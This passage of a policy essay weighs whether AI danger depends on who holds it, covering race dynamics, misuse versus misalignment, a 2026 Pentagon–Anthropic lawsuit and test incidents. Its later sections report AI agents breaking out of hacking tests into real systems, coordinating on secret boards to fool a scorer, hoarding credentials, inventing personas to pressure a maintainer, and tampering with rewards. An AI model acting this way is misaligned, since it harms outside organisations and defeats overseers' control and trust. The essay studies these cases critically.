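Care also takes time, the subject of Amodei's September essay. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

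He admits care has not been enough so far. Unlike Gyges, he treats the Hugging Face incident as misalignment, and he thinks a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have done catastrophic damage. Similar but milder incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. In Part 2 he therefore wants legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies, as well as limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

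Amodei also thinks one careful company can make the others more careful, which he calls a "race to the top." When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The method works best for the company in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

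Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI on his blog, thezvi, objected in December 2026 that Amodei asserts all this more than he argues for it. He describes Amodei's position as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz grants that bad builders can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he sees no explanation of why Anthropic would be able to build far more powerful systems safely. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe it can't, but Mowshowitz does not see why Anthropic would find that out in time, or why it would then stop. He also thinks that the race to the top draws other companies into the race to superintelligence, and that the standard at the "top" is still "woefully inadequate."

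He is mostly right about the gap in the argument. Amodei gives a reason to expect that studying current models will reduce the risk, but does not show by how much. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10%. His estimate covers all developers, so it does not contradict Amodei's claim about what the right choices could achieve, but it does suggest that the industry is not yet making them. Anthropic's promise to stop would be worth more if the company said in advance which findings would make it stop.

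Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would favor an indefinite pause if every country joined it. If so, Amodei is going ahead because he fears who else might build AI. Otherwise, he must think the benefits are worth the remaining risk even without a rival.

### Keeping it from rivals and rogue groups

Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted in January, he described China as an autocracy with high-tech surveillance and as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote. He named AI companies as the next tier of risk. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and that democracies already have a substantial advantage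 in computing power. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

The harm in this argument, unlike the one that worries Yudkowsky, comes from AI that works exactly as its holder wants. A government could use it to watch and repress everyone in the country, for example. Such a government would threaten its own citizens first. To show that it would also endanger other countries, the argument must also assume that a lead in AI would give a state power over its rivals.

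Terrorists and other rogue groups are a separate problem, because the threat of retaliation may not deter them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable models away from such groups, much as governments try to do with fissile material. How much more harm these groups could do with AI is an empirical question.

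For the great powers, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose deterrence instead. If one state tried to build a superintelligence and dominate the rest, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore have reason to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by attacking data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this threat to discourage any such attempt, and they oppose an American crash program to build superintelligence. Someone can therefore think that holders differ enormously and still reject a race.

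### If winning is worth so much

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more general case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They assume, as a supporter of the race must, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. They then argue that these assumptions make the race disastrous.

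If the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage, China would know it and would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished, so the race could start a war it was meant to win. A system that could defeat a nuclear-armed state would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn to control it. Even if they kept control, a small group of Americans would have enough power to threaten their own democracy. All three dangers grow with the size of the advantage, which is also what makes the race look worthwhile.

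Others have made parts of this argument about Amodei. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated," and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a similar point about Amodei's plan to share chips only among trusted countries, arguing that a catastrophic loss of control would not spare the members. An essay in Current Affairs calls his division of the world into democracies and autocracies childlike and says that it leads to an arms race.

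Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each will race if it expects the other to. Their argument does not show that coming second would be safe. An American president who was sure that China would race regardless could accept the whole argument and still race, so much depends on whether each country could check what the other was doing.

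Verifying limits on AI training would be difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing left out underground tests, which no country could detect from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

The same column describes a model of the race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two players' choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up.

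The New Indian Express reads Amodei's plan as a response to the last of these cases, because he would slow American development and use export controls to keep China from taking advantage. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. The column therefore criticizes Amodei's essay for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

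The United States can be asked to slow down and widen its lead at once, although the column also describes a tension between the two aims. They are compatible because a country with a long lead can more easily go slowly. But China may treat the attempt to widen the lead as part of a race, whatever Amodei intends. In Part 2 he denies that he wants to rush out a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one.

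### Where the arguments conflict

Gyges, Amodei and Trump could all say that the danger depends on who holds AI and still disagree about what to do next. Amodei wants to slow down because people may lose control of AI. If Gyges is right that AI obeys instructions and that people can switch it off, most of the reason for slowing down disappears. Somebody who shares Gyges's confidence and also fears China has strong reason to speed up. Gyges does not argue for speeding up, and accuses the AI companies of talking up an arms race that is good for business.

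A simple calculation shows how much turns on control. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first settles the outcome, and that a rival has a chance q of beating a responsible leader to it. The total risk is

(1 − q) × (leader's risk) + q × (rival's risk)

Suppose also that slowing down raises q from 10% to 20%. As in the earlier example, the chance of deliberate catastrophe is 0.1% with the leader and 30% with the rival. All these numbers are invented.

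| Belief about control | Leader races | Leader slows down |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what it is told (c = 0 for both) | 3% | 6% |
| Care works but takes time (leader's c falls from 0.2 to 0.05, rival's stays at 0.2) | 22% | 13% |
| Nobody can control it (c = 0.99 for both) | 99% | 99% |

If AI always obeys, slowing down doubles the risk, because the only significant danger is that the rival wins. If careful development makes AI safer but takes time, slowing down cuts the risk by more than 40%, and is the better choice until the rival's chance of winning reaches about 45%. In the last row, speed doesn't affect the risk, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop.

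The table favors racing in one respect, because it leaves out the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. If racing added even a 5% chance of a catastrophic war, it would be the worse choice in the first row as well. But the table also assumes that the leader would use the extra time to make its AI safer, as Amodei says it should. If the leader slowed down without making its AI safer, c would still be 0.2, and the risk would rise from 22% to about 25%.

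## The case that no holder can be trusted

That calculation assumes that a responsible leader who keeps control of a superintelligence has only a 0.1% chance of deliberately causing a catastrophe with it. Some people think that figure is too low for any company or government. Nobody has ever had that much power over everyone else, so nobody has a record of using it well. A company that behaves well with today's models, while courts, customers and rivals are watching, might behave differently once none of them could stop it.

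### When AI does what it is told

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. If an AGI is misaligned, it may take power from humanity because, as MIRI argues, power helps with almost any goal. If it is aligned, it does what some person or group wants, and they can use it to take power from everybody else. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also believe that a person commanding an equally capable, obedient one could do the same.

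The second half of the dilemma comes from Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. Misuse on this scale requires some success at alignment, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores his orders. Research that makes AI easier to control may therefore make it more useful to him.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this is true of several methods now in use. The most common is learning from feedback, in which people or another AI model rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like those rated highly. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. But a helpful and honest model is also a better assistant to someone planning an attack, and anyone who can retrain the model can cheaply undo its harmlessness training. "Constitutional AI: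 Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a version in which a model gives the feedback, acknowledged that the method would also make harmful systems easier to train.

Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity as it runs. Researchers can use it to make a model more or less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so for now the only people who can use it are the model's developers, anyone who steals its weights, and, if the weights are open, anyone who downloads them.

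The conflict is clearest in corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. Safety researchers want it because it would let them fix a system that turned out to have the wrong goals. But whoever takes over a corrigible system can also "correct" it to serve them. An AGI that resists misuse would be safer in bad hands, but a good holder might be unable to fix a mistake in its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see less of a problem with research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behavior stable when users try to trick it, because this doesn't give anyone a new way to steer the model.

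They call the problem a tradeoff and not a strict dilemma because reducing one risk doesn't always increase the other. In principle, developers could align an AGI with everybody's interests, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm. They might also align it well enough that it didn't seize power, but not well enough for anyone to carry out a long plan with it. Some misaligned systems may also be less dangerous than others. An AI with a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, has less use for power than one that wants to maximize pleasure forever. In practice, though, anyone with full access to the system could use the same methods to realign it with their own interests.

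A simple formula shows when better alignment lowers the total risk. Let a be the chance that an AI does what its holder wants, k the chance of catastrophe if it does not, and w the chance that the holder uses an obedient AI to cause one. Then

Risk = (1 − a)k + aw

Raising a reduces the risk only if k is greater than w. Suppose w is 30%. If a disobedient AI would cause a catastrophe 80% of the time, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the risk from 55% to 35%. If it would do so only 20% of the time, the same progress in alignment raises the risk from 25% to 29%. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why people disagree about the value of alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares put k close to 1, which would make an obedient superintelligence safer than a disobedient one with almost any holder. Gyges thinks people can switch AI off, which makes k small and leaves w as the thing to worry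 about.

The formula treats w as fixed, but governments can change it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favor measures that should lower both risks, such as slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess models before release, and requiring companies to know who their customers are. They expect these measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover, which by assumption nobody could resist once it began.

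### Which takeover would be worse

The formula also counts both catastrophes as equally bad. Davidson (2025) questions this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He finds today's models kinder, more patient and more honest than people, and thinks training explains why. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both. Developers try to reward AI only for good behavior, and they can watch a model much more closely than a society can watch its members.

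But the average person would not seize power over the world, and the average AI might not either. Davidson therefore compares only the people and AIs that would, and this can reverse which of the two ranks higher. Suppose we score people and AIs from 0 to 100 on how well they would treat everyone else if they ruled the world, and that only those who score below 40 would try to rule it. All the scores are invented.

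| | 90 out of 100 score | 10 out of 100 score | Average of all | Average of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 30 | 57 | 30 |
| AIs | 80 | 5 | 72.5 | 5 |

The AIs are better on average by more than 15 points, but the AIs that take over are far worse than the people who do. The ranking reverses because the AIs vary more than the people do. Davidson thinks this may be true of real AIs, since we know roughly what people care about and much less about what future AIs will care about.

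He then questions whether AIs seize power because they score low. An AI with admirable aims might take over simply because its training failed to make it defer to people. In the example, if a third of the AIs that seized power scored 80 and the rest scored 5, their average would be 30, the same as the people's. If more than a third scored 80, a human takeover would be worse on average.

The people who seize power would not be typical either. Even if callous and self-obsessed people are rare, Davidson expects to find them among those who try to rule the world. He also thinks people are more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful. He expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid stupid and very damaging mistakes, though he admits that a dictator who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too. A dictator who already had everything might also have less reason to mistreat anybody. In what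 he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

He raises one of the best objections himself. Future models may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as software projects, where they earn rewards for success rather than kindness. The resulting drives might lead an AI to use the future for something worthless to people. He also worried that developers would end up rewarding very capable AIs for tricking them. According to Breakthrough Journal, something similar had already happened with the much weaker agents that broke into Hugging Face. MIRI's point that developers can score an AI's behavior but not its aims also weakens his case, because he infers good values largely from good behavior.

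Davidson's answer also depends on his question, which is mostly how well the distant future would go by human standards. Someone who cares more about the people alive today might prefer a dictator, who would probably want some of them around, to an AI that had no use for them.

People who distrust every holder don't need Davidson's ranking to be right. If a human takeover would be even roughly as bad as an AI takeover, making AI obedient solves only part of the problem. That would not justify developers leaving AI misaligned, because the comparison is about how bad each takeover would be, not how likely it is.

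### Who decides which holders are responsible

If a government tried to license only developers who would never abuse their power, the people who most want power would still have reason to apply. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, predicts that people who crave power but cannot get a powerful model will seek senior jobs at the organizations that have one, or in the government departments that make the rules.

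Officials and developers may also disagree about what responsibility requires, much as governments disagree about which states are fit to hold nuclear weapons. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic took such a disagreement to court. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms had barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision.

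That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

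Each side had a reasonable complaint about the other. A promise to do only what is lawful is worth less when it comes from a government, which can change the law or decide how to read it. But if Anthropic can veto military decisions, it has power that voters did not give it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, makes this second complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), which objects to a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over lawful uses of it.

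Two courts then reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was about "trust," which it said Anthropic had forfeited by being hostile in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She did not believe officials feared sabotage, since they had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the designation. Anthropic responded that it still wanted to work with the government on national security, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*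 (2026).

On September 25 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two cases involved different statutes. The law before Lin covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The other covers "any person" who might sabotage it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified. Judge Gregory Katsas, whose opinion is quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not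 to penalize an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

The rulings conflict partly because they involved different statutes, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. The majority's reading of the statute also resembles the equal-risk claim, since it covers what a supplier can do to a system, regardless of the supplier's reasons. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds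 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month.

OpenAI's position makes the Pentagon's judgment harder to understand. In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The details of those contracts may give the military more room than Anthropic's terms did, but the government called Anthropic a security risk and kept working with OpenAI, whose limits sound much the same.

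Anthropic saw its two refusals as part of being responsible, while to the Pentagon they were the danger. An official who licensed AI developers would have to choose between those views, and the next administration might choose differently.

### Promises that change

Developers change their minds too. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that their work would be open for everyone to use, but by early 2019 it was withholding the weights of its language model GPT-2. Howard called that decision controversial and, at the time, unusual, though someone worried about malicious users might call it an improvement. Meta long championed open models, then stopped releasing them, and said in August 2026 that it would soon release some again.

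In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. That November the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Its signers accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

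Twelve days later, in Part 2 of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was real, but the company chose its length and could end it.

A regulator who had licensed Anthropic in 2025 because of its promise to pause alone would have found the promise gone a few months later. A company can have a good reason to drop such a promise. Even Yudkowsky argues that stopping one developer accomplishes little while the others carry on. Suppose a responsible holder has a 5% chance each year of ceasing to be responsible, because of a new chief executive, an election or pressure from investors. The chance that it is still responsible after 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So even a government that chose well at the start would need some way to take a superintelligence back from its holder, who might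 by then be powerful enough to refuse.

### Giving it to everyone

Howard concludes that powerful AI should be spread widely. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A company can make it safer only by keeping the model to itself and offering the public a restricted service. The people inside the company still have the full model, which is much more powerful than the service, and they can use it to build better models. Licensing would protect their lead, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

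He also expects the restrictions to fail. Models are easy to copy, so restrictions would leave them in the hands of organizations rich enough to train their own and people unscrupulous enough to steal them. He would rather trust society at large, as Enlightenment thinkers did when they asked what would happen if everyone had an education and a vote. He argues that most people are not "Bad Guys," and that experts with full access to the best models could help everyone else defend themselves. He thinks governments should regulate dangerous uses of AI and protect things like DNA printers, instead of restricting who may develop a model.

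Some of Howard's claims have held up poorly. He thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. That forecast now looks much too low. He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used the system. Testing is a kind of use, but a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to the test.

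Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made a similar argument about superintelligence. He published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* on August 10, 2026, thirteen days after his Wall Street Journal article *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. He calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their systems. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

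Zuckerberg shares Altman's 2015 hope that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, but he says more about who would do it. He wants police and armies to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He also wants labs to give the government early versions of new models so that it can fix weaknesses before the public gets access. His plan therefore relies on trusting the government with a head start.

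Zuckerberg's plan also relies on trusting Meta. Most people would get their superintelligence as a service on Meta's computers, so Howard's objection to restricted services applies. Open weights would spread the full power of a model, but Zuckerberg promises only "some" open models. He offers a private mode in which Meta could not see what users do, and says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Their power could restrain him, but he also describes Meta as founder-controlled, so it is unclear how long they could resist him.

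The main objection to spreading AI is that a balance of power works only against harms that defenders can stop or repair. In a dispute between two superintelligent lawyers, the loser can appeal. But suppose a billion people each have a superintelligence, and one in a million tries to use it to start a pandemic. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each of those thousand attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they have a 99.99% chance, it is still almost 10%. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge, and that Meta would adjust its strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that this gives no answer to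 an engineered pandemic or another harm that nobody could undo. By the time a case appeared, it might be too late to adjust.

Platformer also complains that Zuckerberg turns safety into a question of who has the power, and neglects whether anyone can control the AI. His essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated through secret message boards instead of restraining each other, and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them. These agents all came from one company, whereas Zuckerberg wants agents with different owners and models with different values, which might be less likely to cooperate. He can also point out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to deal with the incident. But agents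 from different companies could still learn the same bad habits if their developers trained them similarly.

Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance might fail. An AI that improved itself might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same computing power. He hopes that several labs would reach this point at about the same time, and wants people to direct the great majority of computing power toward their own goals. But if a single AI got there first, by his figure it would need only 1% of the world's computing power to slightly outmatch everyone using the other 99%.

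### Giving it to nobody

If nobody is fit to hold a superintelligence, the obvious alternative is not to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares reach this conclusion because they think any holder would lose control. Someone who expects the holder to keep control can also reach it, out of fear of what the holder would do. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responded to Zuckerberg by calling for governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said that Meta's path led to human "replacement and disempowerment," and that people could get scientific breakthroughs from AI tools they can control.

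A ban would give up any advances in medicine and science that only a superintelligence could make. For people who distrust everyone, the more serious objection is that somebody has to enforce the ban. Howard argues that enforcement would require surveillance of all the world's computers, because the processors that train AI also run computer games, and people could connect their machines over the internet to train a model together. He quotes Yo Shavit, who has studied how to monitor AI chips and considers it unethical to police how individuals use their own computers. A government with that much access to private life could become the tyranny the ban was supposed to prevent.

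The amount of surveillance a ban needs depends on how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous AI. As long as that requires huge data centers, inspectors can focus on those and leave home computers alone. Several governments could also share the work, so that no single government controlled it. Inspecting data centers gives a government far less power than owning a superintelligence would, so a person can distrust all governments and still prefer inspections. This position becomes harder to defend if better methods let people build the same AI with fewer chips, since inspectors would then have to watch many more people.

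Most of these proposals also allow the ban to end. The Future of Life Institute's ban would end once scientists judged superintelligence safe and the public wanted it. Scientists would have to judge whether people were safe from whoever held it, and someone would still have to decide who could build it first.

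## Do a developer's intentions and care make its AI safer?

Amodei thinks a developer's care lowers c, the chance that people lose control of an AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would barely help with a superintelligence. All the evidence comes from weaker systems, and much of it dates from 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organizations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. Developers run such tests partly to learn what malicious people could do with a model, and nobody at the four companies wanted a real break-in.

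### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an AI agent has to break into practice software and bring back a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but agents got onto the internet and left one another messages on an improvised message board. Between July 10 and 13 they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that people share online, and took some private data and login credentials. They then targeted OpenAI's own research network, and had administrator access to part of it by July 19, when a security alert led staff to stop the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an internal research model that the company never planned to release.

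Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models and data on its site. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which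 they describe as often unreliable. Some of their figures are estimates.

Many of the agents were stuck on ExploitGym exercises that had no solution, which its makers had not realized. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board during the attack came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

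The agents' written reasoning shows they recognized the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their "peers." Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. A few declined, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left.

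### Break-ins at other companies

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to the disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into three organizations, beginning in April. Irregular, a contractor, had supplied the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access and that everything around it was a simulation.

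The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs where it did this, it eventually recognized that the company was real but did not stop for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real computers ran it. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay," but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped on its own once it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

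Irregular had also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a real website after another coincidence of names. Two days later, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service. According to reporting quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real. Google gave that as its reason for not telling the public, who learned of the break-ins from the Wall Street Journal in September.

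The next case involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers before and after release. In late July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on so that the agents could fetch tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI was running such a test, without closer monitoring, four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

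### Poor oversight or the wrong goals

Much of this looks like ordinary carelessness. Irregular left a connection open, and neither it nor its clients noticed for months. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) traces the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI cases to that one company. AISI concedes that it accepted the risk of an open connection when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough.

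The testers had also switched off the models' usual safeguards, to measure what they could do without them. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these exercises can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't using them on these tests. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. One of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered.

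All these failures have known remedies, and developers have since adopted many of them. But poor oversight explains only why the agents were able to attack outsiders, not why they tried to.

In one of the model's training runs, OpenAI found that it increasingly probed its surroundings for ways to cheat and increasingly communicated with other agents without permission. Breakthrough Journal's essay pointed out that training rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI had wanted a model that solved problems and stayed within its permissions, but this one could explain that an attack was unauthorized and then carry it out. This fits MIRI's argument that a system can understand what people want without having the same goals.

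Anthropic moved toward the same view over the summer. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been misinformed about where it was. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, because the models seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet for a narrow task. AISI's runs are hard to blame entirely on a confusing test, because although some of its agents had impossible instructions, others went out of bounds when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

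Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that the OpenAI and Anthropic models apparently stayed focused on their assigned tests, so none of this shows an AI with a grand plan. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls what the models did "genie behavior", a fair description of agents that pursue a request by means the person asking would never have accepted.

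The Hugging Face case went somewhat further. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own exercises to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Others knowingly risked failing their exercises to run experiments for the rest. Wijk and colleagues describe agents recruiting others that had little time left and pressing them to volunteer. MIRI predicts that systems with almost any goal will seek resources, and these agents did so when their goal was only a passing score. But they were disorganized, got in one another's way and never found a general method of fooling the scorer.

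The two explanations are compatible. The agents had acquired habits that OpenAI did not want, and better oversight would probably have stopped them before they reached Hugging Face. Amodei's position requires more, because oversight that can stop today's agents might not stop a superintelligence. Careful developers would also have to give their models better habits or find a way to keep oversight ahead of the models' abilities.

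### What careful training changes

Anthropic deliberately omitted some of the usual care when it trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training exercises in which models had cheated or could easily have done so. Developers normally try to remove or repair such exercises. Anthropic then tested the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic has released, did not behave nearly as badly in the hacking simulations.

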